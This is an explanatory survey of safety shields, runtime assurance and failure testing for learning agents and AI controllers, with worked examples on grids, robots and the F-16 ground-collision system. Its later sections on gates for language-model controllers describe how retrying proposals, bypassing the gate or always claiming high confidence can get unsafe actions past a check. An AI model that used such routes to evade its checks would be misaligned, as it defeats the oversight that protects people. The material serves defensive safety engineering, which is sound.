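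Even with a good harness, the risk depends on the model. Suppose the harness misses one harmful attempt in fifty. If the model makes such an attempt in 1% of runs, harm occurs in 0.02% of runs. If it does so in 20% of runs, harm occurs in 0.4%, and the harness has to interrupt nearly a fifth of all runs. These figures assume the harness misses the same share of attempts in both cases, but a more capable model might make fewer attempts and choose ones that are harder to detect.

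## Shields that restrict an agent's actions

Once the braking robot is in state (0, 2), no warning can prevent the crash. A *shield* intervenes earlier, while the robot can still stop. It sits between an agent and its environment and blocks every action after which a violation might become impossible to prevent. To identify these actions, it needs a model of what the environment can do, which a basic monitor does not need.

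In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built shields for agents that use *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such an agent tries random actions, so it can cause harm long before it learns anything useful. The shield restricts the agent's actions both during and after training.

### Building a shield on a small grid

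Suppose a robot moves around this invented grid.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Fire exit | Dry | Dry | Dry |
| **B** | Dry | Wet | Wet | Stairs |

At each step, the robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell. If it is on a wet cell, it may instead slide one cell to the right, whatever it chose. The robot must never fall down the stairs or spend more than two steps in a row at the fire exit.

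The method of Alshiekh and colleagues has five steps.

1. Translate the requirement into a *safety automaton*, which has a failure state that the run must never reach. Here the automaton has to remember whether the robot is on its first or second step at the fire exit.
2. Describe the environment by an *abstraction*, a second automaton that lists what can happen after each action, without probabilities. Here it records the robot's cell and the possible slides.
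3. Combine the two automata into one. Apart from failure, the result has eight states: A1 on the first step, A1 on the second step, A2, A3, A4, B1, B2 and B3.
4. Treat the combination as a *safety game* between two players. The robot chooses its actions, and the environment chooses whatever the abstraction leaves open. The robot wins if the game never reaches failure. Find the *winning region*, the set of states from which the robot can win no matter what the environment does.
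5. In each state of the winning region, allow exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another state in the region.

We find the winning region by starting with all eight states and removing those that the robot might be unable to survive. We remove B3 first, because the floor there can carry the robot onto the stairs whatever it does. That makes B2 a losing state too, since the floor can carry the robot from B2 to B3. No other state needs to be removed, so the winning region is the remaining six states.

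From B1, the robot may therefore stay or go up, but not right. From A2, A3 and A4, it may not go down. At the fire exit, it may stay after its first step but must leave after its second. The move from B1 to B2 breaks neither rule, and B2 is two cells from the stairs, but the shield blocks the move because whether the robot stayed safe would then depend on chance.

The winning region is an inductive invariant of the shielded system, so the guarantee covers runs of any length. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, taking that action would leave a positive probability of a later violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

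One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could then fill it.

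### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision, and the agent picks one. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. This kind also works with an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can also submit several ranked actions, and the shield picks the first safe one.

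When a shield replaces an agent's unsafe action during training, the designer can punish the agent for the unsafe action or give that action the reward that the replacement earned. Neither method makes the shield unnecessary after training. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid the unsafe action, and an agent that receives the replacement's reward may learn to rely on being corrected.

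Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. Computing a shield for the grids, the car and the tank took at most two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, where the agent controls a submarine, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface. The shielded agent never broke them and scored about the same as the unshielded one. In the larger grid, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions and was not punished when the shield corrected its choice.

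### Shields with a probability threshold

In the three-state warehouse chain, a collision is always possible, so the winning region is empty and a shield that demands certainty would find no safe action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. For each action a, their shield computes v(a), the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve after taking a. It allows the action if

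δ · v(a) ≤ v(best),

where "best" is the safest action available and δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.5 and the safest action has a risk of 1%, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2%. If the safest action has no risk, it allows only actions without risk.

The main test was Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. On the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the agent won no games with or without the shield. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which wasn't far enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player. In a simulated warehouse with forklifts, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

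Other shields use an absolute threshold. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) allows every action whose v(a), computed over a fixed number of steps, is at most θ. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

The risk of a whole run can exceed θ. Suppose a robot passes 100 crossings in a shift. At each one it can wait, which is free of risk, or carry on, which has a 1% risk of collision. If it carries on once, it could still wait at all the remaining crossings, so the lowest achievable risk when it carries on is 1%. A shield with θ = 1% therefore lets it carry on. The same calculation applies at every later crossing, so the shield lets the robot carry on every time. A robot that does so has a collision with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

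The 1% figure is correct if the robot acts as carefully as possible after the current action, but the shield doesn't make it do so. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a series of bad choices could still make a violation likely. Brorholt and colleagues also note that their shield ignores the risk the agent has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable.

Such shields can still prevent most accidents. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to cross a slippery grid beside lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it fell into the lava only a few times during training, while an unshielded agent kept falling in throughout.

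Dividing the limit among the steps would give a real bound. With θ = 0.01%, the union bound would keep the risk over 100 crossings below 1%. But the robot could then never carry on, even though carrying on once would be within the 1% limit.

### Shields that carry a risk budget

The remedy is again to keep the remaining risk budget in the state. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to shield learning agents. The agent's state becomes a pair (s, q), where q is the remaining budget. At each step, the agent chooses an action and proposes a budget for each possible next state s′. The shield allows only combinations in which these budgets average at most q, with an unsafe state counting as 1. Each budget must also be at least β(s′), an upper bound on the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from s′.

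The agent may also choose between actions at random. In the earlier example with two crossings, the 0.2% left after a fast first crossing was too little for the robot to be certain of taking the second one fast. Under this shield, it could still take the second one fast with a probability of one quarter.

The main theorem is that any policy that chooses based on (s, q) reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p, the initial budget. This bound holds from the start of training onward. A second theorem is that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that respect the limit. As β approaches the exact values, the performance of the best policy under the shield approaches this optimum, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit.

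The shield must use an upper bound for β. The usual algorithm for computing the lowest achievable risk starts from zero and works upwards, so if it stops early, its answer is too low. The shield might then give a state less budget than even the safest policy needs there, and the guarantee would fail. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a method that also approaches the answer from above.

The theorem assumes that the number of states is finite, that the probabilities that matter for safety are known exactly, and that some policy can meet the limit. The three-state warehouse chain would fail the last condition, because the limit applies to runs of any length and the chain's risk approaches 100% in the long run. A designer could fix that by ending the run after 1,000 decisions and making the number of decisions left part of the state.

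The tests covered six simulated tasks, the largest a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six. Agents trained with two standard methods that build the safety constraint into the learning process also learned to satisfy it, but neither method earned good rewards on every task. The shielded agent usually learned a little more slowly than an unshielded one, and much more slowly in two tasks where it had to find a way around lava on the direct route.

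### Safety and freedom conflict

A shield that requires certainty makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can do both for every system when safety is defined by a probability limit strictly between 0 and 1.

The counterexample has only five states. A fair coin sends the robot into the left or the right aisle. In each aisle it can drive carefully, which is safe, or recklessly, which always ends in a collision. The limit on collision risk is 50%. A robot that is reckless only in the left aisle, or only in the right, has a 50% risk, which is within the limit. A robot that is reckless in both aisles has a 100% risk.

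If the robot is in the left aisle and about to drive recklessly, the run so far doesn't show what it would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with a safe policy. If the shield allows the action, it has to block reckless driving on the right, which interferes with the other safe policy. The budget-carrying shield avoids this dilemma because the agent must declare, before the coin lands, how it divides the budget between the aisles. Heck and colleagues want shields that work with any agent, including one that makes no such declaration.

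They describe two extreme solutions. An *optimistic* shield is based on the assumption that the robot would have been as careful as possible in all the situations that didn't arise. It never blocks a safe policy, but here it would allow reckless driving in both aisles. A *pessimistic* shield is based on the worst-case assumption about those situations. It keeps every policy safe, but here it would allow only careful driving.

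Between these extremes are *saturated* shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any additional policy. One example is a shield that permits reckless driving on the left but never on the right. There are usually many saturated shields, so somebody has to decide which risks are most useful to allow.

### Computing a shield while the agent works

Heck and colleagues use an online shield that expands according to what the agent tries. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it goes through the choices it blocked and adds each one to the allowed set if the worst policy the enlarged shield would permit still meets the limit. If the robot first tries to be reckless on the left, the shield permits this in later runs, and the right aisle stays off limits.

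The shield must not change until the run ends. If it updated immediately, it would allow recklessness on whichever side the coin landed on, and the robot would crash every time even though every version of the shield was safe.

They compared several shields on four simulated systems. The results below are for an agent that ignores safety in a power-management task. Without a shield, it fails in 47.9% of runs. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

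| Limit | Certainty shield | Threshold shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% risk, 77.1% allowed | 47.9% risk, about 100% allowed | 1.0% risk, 79.0% allowed |
| 5% | 0% risk, 77.1% allowed | 47.9% risk, about 100% allowed | 4.7% risk, 83.9% allowed |
| 20% | 0% risk, 77.1% allowed | 47.9% risk, about 100% allowed | 6.2% risk, 87.0% allowed |

The threshold shield had no effect on this task, even with a limit of 1%. On other tasks it often allowed no more than the certainty shield. The online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second and used less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. Its weakness is that it tracks whole histories, so permission to take a risk after one history doesn't carry over to a similar one. When an agent moved a drone at random, the online shield allowed hardly any more than the certainty shield. A version that ignores the history learns faster in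 some tasks, but in many it allows considerably less.

"Online" can also mean that the shield calculates risks during the run, for the states the agent might soon reach, so nobody has to analyse the whole model in advance. Such a shield looks only a limited number of steps ahead. On the small grid, looking two steps ahead from B1 would miss the danger of moving right, because the robot needs three steps to reach the stairs.

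### Shields learned without a complete model

All the guarantees so far require a model. Brorholt and colleagues relax this requirement slightly by assuming that the designer knows which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. While the agent learns its task, their method counts how often each state follows each action and estimates a range for each probability. It recomputes the shield as these ranges narrow.

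The designer has to choose how the shield handles uncertainty about an action's risk. Suppose the risk estimated from the data is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* one uses 10% and allows it. The robust shield is safer, but if it blocks too much, the agent never collects the data that would show the action to be acceptable.

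Small risks are especially hard to learn. Suppose a model has 1,000 unknown probabilities, and the ranges estimated for them must all be correct with 95% confidence. The union bound then allows each range a 0.005% chance of being wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for estimates from counts, 1,000 trials of an action determine each probability only to within about 7 percentage points. Narrowing this to 0.1 points takes about 5.3 million trials. A robust shield with a 1% limit would therefore block nearly everything for a long time, unless it used estimates with weaker guarantees.

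*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model. It keeps the budget in the state but replaces β with a *critic*, a neural network that learns to estimate the lowest future cost after each action. The paper proves that the average cost of a run is at most the budget plus 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error in any situation. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later costs less weight.

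This guarantee is much weaker than the one for a known model. It limits an average cost rather than the probability of failure, and with γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for less than 1% of its actual size. Even if the critic is never off by more than 0.1, the extra term is 20, twice the limit of 10 that applied in four of the six test tasks. Nobody can measure Δ directly, because that would require knowing the true lowest costs.

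ProSh nevertheless did well in these tests, which used simulated robots. It stayed under the cost limit throughout on two running tasks, and after a short initial phase on two tasks that involved driving in circles. On the last two tasks, in which a robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards, ProSh's average cost was within the limit, but the variation between training runs extended above it. The only method that was consistently safe on those two tasks earned almost no reward.

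Another approach is to learn the risk of a whole manoeuvre. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier shields that combine logical rules with probabilities and need no full model look only one or a few steps ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, they train a critic to estimate the probability that an *option*, a course of action lasting several steps, will finish safely. In a simulated city, training was considerably safer with this shield than with the step-by-step version, and task performance was about the same.

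### When the agent can't see everything

These methods mostly assume that the shield has access to the current state. On the small grid, suppose a faulty sensor can't distinguish A2 from B1. Moving right is harmless in A2 but not in B1, so a shield that allows only moves certain to be safe has to block it in both. Poor sensors therefore make such a shield stricter, even if the environment stays the same.

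If the shield has probabilities for the possible states, it can average the risk over them. Suppose a scanner's reading means there is a 20% chance that somebody is near, and carrying on near a person has a 1% risk of collision. Then carrying on now has a 0.2% risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) handles noisy sensors similarly, with a program that combines logical safety rules with the sensors' probabilities. A full solution would also have to consider what the agent might observe later. The state of the game would then be the set of probabilities for where the robot might be, and solving it would take more computation.

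### Wrong models and blocked work

The most common criticism of shields is that they shift the difficulty of ensuring safety to modeling the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that the need for a model is their method's main downside but argue that it is unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, something has to specify which actions are unsafe in which states. The model can be much simpler than the real environment, as long as it includes everything that can happen. For instance, the model for the water tank's shield can leave out how much energy the heater uses.

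An abstraction is dangerous if it omits something the environment can do. If the designer wrongly marks B2 as dry, the shield lets the robot enter it, and the floor can then carry the robot to the stairs. Under this construction, the agent also wins the game if the environment does something the abstraction rules out. Every action then counts as safe, so the shield stops restricting the agent just when the model has proved wrong. It would be better for the designer to treat such an event as an alarm.

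The shield also enforces only the rules in its specification. In Seaquest, it made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, but neither of its two rules dealt with enemy vessels.

An abstraction that includes too much causes the opposite problem, which is that it restricts the agent needlessly. If the wet floor dries and nobody updates the model, the robot still has to keep off half of row B. A shield can block useful behaviour even when its model is exact. In one of Heck and colleagues' tasks, a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, an agent that ignored safety had a 12.5% risk of falling in. With a risk limit of 20%, this agent needed no correction, yet the certainty shield allowed only 2% of its choices, while the online shield allowed 93.6%. With a limit of 5%, the online shield also allowed only 2%.

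## Runtime assurance with a backup controller

Building a shield requires working out which actions are safe in each state. *Runtime assurance* requires only one simple controller that engineers have proved safe and a rule for when it takes over. The best-known version, the *Simplex architecture*, dates from the 1990s and has three parts.

- The *unverified controller* does the normal work. It can be a neural network, a person or anything else.
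- The *backup controller* does something simple, such as braking.
- The *decision module* checks what the unverified controller is about to do and hands control to the backup if necessary.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify the backup controller and the decision module in advance, but not the unverified controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module also returns control to the unverified controller once the system is safe and stable again.

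### Switching while the backup can still recover

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car still meets the requirement not to hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time. The decision module therefore has to switch to the backup controller while the system is still in the backup's *recoverable set*, the states from which the backup can keep the system safe.

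Suppose a neural network now sets the speed of the braking robot. The network can change the speed by at most 1 at each step, and the backup controller lowers the speed by 1 at each step until the robot stops. The backup needs one more metre to stop from speed 2 and none from speed 1 or 0, so the recoverable set is the invariant I from the earlier proof (d ≥ 0, and d ≥ 1 if v = 2).

The decision module accepts a proposed speed only if it would take the robot to a recoverable state. It accepts speed 2 only if the wall is at least three metres away, and speed 1 only if the wall is at least one metre away. A module that checked only for d ≥ 0 would accept speed 2 at two metres, which leads to (0, 2), where it is too late to brake. If the network always proposes full speed, the correct module lets the robot reach (1, 2). The backup then takes over and stops the robot just short of the wall.

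Real systems also keep moving between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common remedy of shrinking the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how often the module checks it. If a robot moves at up to 2 metres per second and the module checks ten times a second, the robot can get 20 cm closer to the wall between checks, so the module has to switch at least 20 cm earlier.

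For complicated systems, the hard part is finding the recoverable set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this is the constraint on the switching rule. If the estimated set is too small, the backup takes over needlessly, and if it includes a state from which the backup can't recover, the guarantee fails.

### From a static proof to every run

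The safety proof shows that the system starts in the recoverable set, that the decision module accepts only actions that keep it there, and that the backup controller also keeps it there. The recoverable set is then an inductive invariant of the closed loop, so no run of any length contains a violation.

A static proof about two small components gives a guarantee about every run of the system, even though nobody has analysed the neural network that is its main controller. Hobbs and colleagues note that the proof doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. They still want some confidence in the main controller itself, and see runtime assurance as an addition to that confidence.

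The proof assumes that the model of the robot's motion is right and that the backup and the decision module run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both components have to work in every control cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either one breaks the guarantee.

Some good backup controllers are too complex to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks during the run can replace the static proof of the backup. For example, a decision module could simulate the backup's next moves before accepting an action and, if the check fails, continue with the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

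### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force has used a runtime assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The unverified controller is the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

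Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed the student three times to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The system is designed to wait until the last instant. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. If it took over earlier, it would interrupt pilots who were deliberately flying low.

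Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. That is an impressive record, given that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. But a count of rescues doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out any emergencies in which the system didn't work. Even if there were none, twelve successes would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails in at most 22% of emergencies. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from this kind of crash, but the laboratory helped develop the system, and its figure is an estimate rather than a proven bound.

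The protection also covers only one requirement. Auto GCAS doesn't prevent mid-air collisions, in which the Air Force has lost an average of one F-16 a year, according to an expert at AFRL. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews (2026) that Auto GCAS also can't act if the mission computer that supplies its data has broken down.

Civil aviation has a standard for this kind of design, F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions too complex to certify that way. It describes four components: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. Each must meet the level of assurance set by a separate safety assessment. The developer can then upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.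 The appendices give several examples, including ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot. The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft.

### Controllers that try again

A pilot or an ordinary controller gives one command at a time, but a language model can submit another proposal whenever the decision module rejects one, or generate fifty and use whichever passes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) analyses how such repeated attempts affect a check that is sometimes wrong. The paper is a preprint labelled as a draft, and it is entirely theoretical.

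Suppose the check wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals. If the controller submits ten bad proposals and the check's errors are independent, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty bad proposals, the probability is about 92%. Ordinary retrying can therefore get a bad proposal past the check, even if the controller isn't trying to evade it.

If the check's errors are not independent, the probability that a bad action gets through can be lower or higher. If the check is wrong about all the proposals or none of them, the probability stays at 5% however many there are. If its errors never coincide, the probability is 50% for ten proposals and 100% for twenty. The error rate per proposal is therefore a poor guide to how often a bad action gets through when the controller can keep trying.

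### Certifying the whole set of admissible actions

To keep repeated attempts from raising the risk, Wan and colleagues have the gate (their term for the checking component) compute the whole set of actions it will admit before the controller proposes any. An action is bad if the backup might not be able to recover after it, and the set is wrong if it contains even one bad action. If the set is wrong with probability at most 5%, a bad action gets through with probability at most 5%, however many times the controller tries, because the gate checks every attempt against the same set. This guarantee no longer holds if the gate computes a new set from fresh random samples for each attempt, because each new set is another chance for error.

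A guarantee that holds for every possible controller must limit how often the set of allowed actions contains a bad one, because a controller with access to the true state could pick a bad action every time the set contained one.

We can build such a set for the braking robot. Suppose it is moving at speed 2, and its sensor shows only that the wall is between two and four metres away. Slowing to speed 1 is safe at every distance in that range, but keeping speed 2 is safe only if the wall is at least three metres away. The gate therefore admits only slowing down. If a better sensor narrowed the range to between three and four metres, the gate could admit both actions.

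The calculation involves no chance, so the only remaining statistical error is that the true distance lies outside the range. If the state consists of several quantities, every range has to contain its true value at the same time. For 13 quantities with 95% ranges and independent errors, all the ranges do so only 51% of the time.

### A bound that survives a change of controller

Let αₜ be an upper limit on the probability that the set at step t is wrong, given everything the gate has observed so far. Let η be the residual risk of the design-time certificate, meaning the probability that the safety argument for the backup and the admitted actions fails even though every set was right. Then

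Pr(violation within T steps) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

If each αₜ is 0.0005% and η is 0.1%, the risk over 1,000 decisions is at most 0.5% + 0.1% = 0.6%.

If every set is right and the certificate holds, the run is safe whichever admitted actions the controller picks. So a violation can occur only if the set is wrong at some step or the certificate fails. By the union bound, the probability of a violation is at most the sum of the probabilities of a wrong set at each step, plus the probability that the certificate fails.

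A different controller will take the robot through different situations, but the limits αₜ and η must hold in all of them. The bound therefore stays the same if the developer retrains or replaces the controller, even in the middle of a run and even if the new controller is designed to cause harm. A worse controller only reduces how much useful work gets done, because the gate rejects more of its proposals and the backup takes over more often.

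This requires strong evidence for αₜ. A new controller might keep steering the robot into dark corners where its sensor works badly. Wan and colleagues point out that conformal guarantees calibrated on one controller's runs don't by themselves cover such a change. A range based on a physical limit to the sensor's error covers it if that limit also holds in the dark corners.

A range can also come with a guarantee for the whole run. If the true state stays inside the range at every step with probability at least 1 − Γ, and the gate calculates its sets without error, the bound is Γ + η. The classic Simplex architecture is the special case in which the module has the exact state, so Γ is zero and the bound is η.

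### Situations the gate can't tell apart

The gate can be both safe and useful only if its sensors provide enough information. Suppose the warehouse robot comes to a corner, and carrying on is safe only if the aisle round the corner is empty. If the scanner can't see round the corner, its readings are the same whether the aisle is empty or somebody is standing there. A gate that admits "carry on" 90% of the time when the aisle is empty will then also admit it 90% of the time when somebody is there.

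Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let α be the probability that the gate's set is wrong when somebody is there, and β the probability that the gate blocks "carry on" when the aisle is empty. Let δ, between 0 and 1, measure how well the gate's information distinguishes the two cases (it is the largest difference that the two cases can make to the probability of any observation). Then

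α + β + δ ≥ 1.

This is because the probability of admitting "carry on" can differ by at most δ between the two cases, whatever rule the gate uses. If δ = 0.3 and the gate blocks 10% of harmless attempts, it makes a dangerous error at least 60% of the time when somebody is there.

The designer can still make the robot safe by other means. A fence could keep people out of the aisle, the gate could allow only actions that are safe in both cases, such as creeping round the corner, or the backup could take over. The limit also concerns the risk given that somebody is there, so if people are rarely in the aisle, the average risk may fit a risk budget.

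### Assumptions that can fail at any step

Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, also a preprint from September 2026, study the same kind of gate for AI agents that use software tools. They start from a set of states proven to be invariant, then ask what happens if the proof's assumptions sometimes fail. At any step, the model might propose something outside the range the proof covers, the harness might get misleading data, an intervention might not be possible, or the environment might behave unexpectedly.

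If the probability of any such failure at step t is at most εₜ, whatever happened before, the union bound limits the risk of leaving the safe states within H steps to the sum of the εₜ. This guarantee works only for a finite horizon. If εₜ is 0.01% at every step, the bound is 10% for 1,000 steps and a trivial 100% for 10,000.

Zhong and Zhu also warn against using the failure rate from a single experiment as εₜ. They treat a type of failure the designer never thought of as an error in the specification, because its probability is unknown.

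Their own experiment shows how much the assumptions matter. With the full harness, a language model completed all 428 task runs in which its proposals stayed within the assumed range, with no violations. But it left that range in another 22 runs, about 5% of the total. If that rate is typical, the bound for a run of this kind can't be much below 5%. When the harness lost its data about the state of the tools, there were still no violations in the 428 runs, but the agent didn't finish any of the tasks.

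The assumption about proposals also makes this guarantee less robust to a change of model than Wan and colleagues' bound. Zhong and Zhu show that a proposal can be useful evidence. Suppose a harness can't detect whether a payment has gone through, but the model proposes paying only when it has no receipt in its history. The harness can infer from the proposal that paying is safe. If a new version of the model also proposes retrying the payment after a connection error, the inference fails and the customer may pay twice. A gate that must work with any controller couldn't use this inference, so it would block the payment until it had independent confirmation.

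### Going around the gate

Wan and colleagues' bound assumes that the controller can act only through the gate. If it can sometimes bypass the gate, its unchecked actions add to the risk. For example, if the controller bypasses the gate in 1% of runs and takes a bad action in half of those, 0.5% of all runs contain an unchecked bad action, almost as much as the 0.6% bound in the earlier example. Waiving the check whenever the controller reports high confidence can have the same effect, because a controller that always reports high confidence would never be checked.

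In flight tests of an earlier version of the F-16 system, pilots could override the automatic pull-up at any time. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, a member of the programme, as saying that a 0.3-second override could result in the loss of hundreds of feet of altitude. The test team concluded that giving pilots total authority to override reduced the protection. The version in service still has an override, so its safety depends partly on when pilots use it.

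On a robot, engineers can run the only cable to the motors through the gate. A software agent that can run its own code is much harder to gate, because its code may reach the network or a database by a route that nobody thought to check. Such an agent may also need a separate gate for each tool, and Wan and colleagues' proof covers only one gate. It may have no safe backup either, since stopping halfway through a database change can be worse than finishing it.

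The probability of a bypass also depends on the controller. A weak model may never find an unguarded route that a more capable one finds within minutes. A developer who swaps in a stronger model can keep the old bound only after checking again that there is no way around the gate.

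## How much tests can show about future runs

A developer who has no proof and no gate can still run the system many times and count the failures. This requires no environment model, but the count is evidence about future runs only if they resemble the tested ones.

### Failure-free tests

In the earlier example, 300 clean shifts showed with 95% confidence that the robot's risk is at most 1% per shift. The same reasoning works for any limit p on the risk per run. The tester picks the number of independent clean runs, n, so that a system with a risk above p would pass with probability at most α:

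(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/α) / p.

The approximation works because −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. The confidence level is 1 − α, so at 95% confidence ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, and the tester needs about 3/p clean runs. For a risk of at most 1%, the exact number of clean runs is 299.

A system that meets the limit can easily fail this test. The warehouse robot has a risk of 0.98% per shift, so it would complete 299 shifts without a collision only about 5% of the time. A robot with a risk of 0.1% would pass only 74% of the time. If the tester decides beforehand to allow one collision, the test takes 473 shifts, and the safer robot would pass 92% of the time.

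Testing single decisions instead of whole shifts doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. By the union bound, keeping the risk over a shift of 1,000 decisions to 1% allows an average failure rate of 0.001% per decision. The formula then requires about 299,600 clean decisions, or about 300 shifts' worth. Each shift supplies 1,000 trials instead of one, but the allowed failure rate is also 1,000 times lower.

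The calculation also assumes that the tested decisions are independent and come from the situations the robot meets in service. Suppose the tester collects 300,000 decisions over ten days, with 30 shifts a day. Each day has an independent 10% chance of a wet floor, and every shift on a wet day ends in a collision. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten days are dry, in which case the tester sees no failures in 300,000 decisions even though the robot's average risk is 10% per shift. Treating the 300 shifts as independent would also be a mistake, because shifts on the same day share the same floor conditions.

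Testers can save a lot of work if they know which situations can lead to a collision. In the three-state chain, a collision can only follow an encounter, and a shift has about ten encounters. A tester who stages encounters needs about 3,000 without a collision to show that the risk in each is at most 0.1%. But the tester then has to get the number of encounters per shift from another source, and the staged encounters must be at least as dangerous as real ones.

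### One failure in a billion hours

Some requirements are far stricter than 1% per run. A common one for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this isn't excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

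At 95% confidence, the formula requires 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a limit ten times stricter, 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. They note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

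Faster testing helps only if the system receives inputs rarely in service. If it receives one a day and a tester can try one every 0.1 seconds, the expected wait falls to 1.32 years. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs per second, and at ten per second the mission limit allows a failure probability of only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working after t₀ hours without a failure. Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer initially considers every rate equally likely. The probability that the system survives another t hours is then

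t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. A 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours would require having already observed a billion. A strong prior belief in the system's reliability would change these odds, but that belief needs its own evidence, and a feasible test adds little to it.

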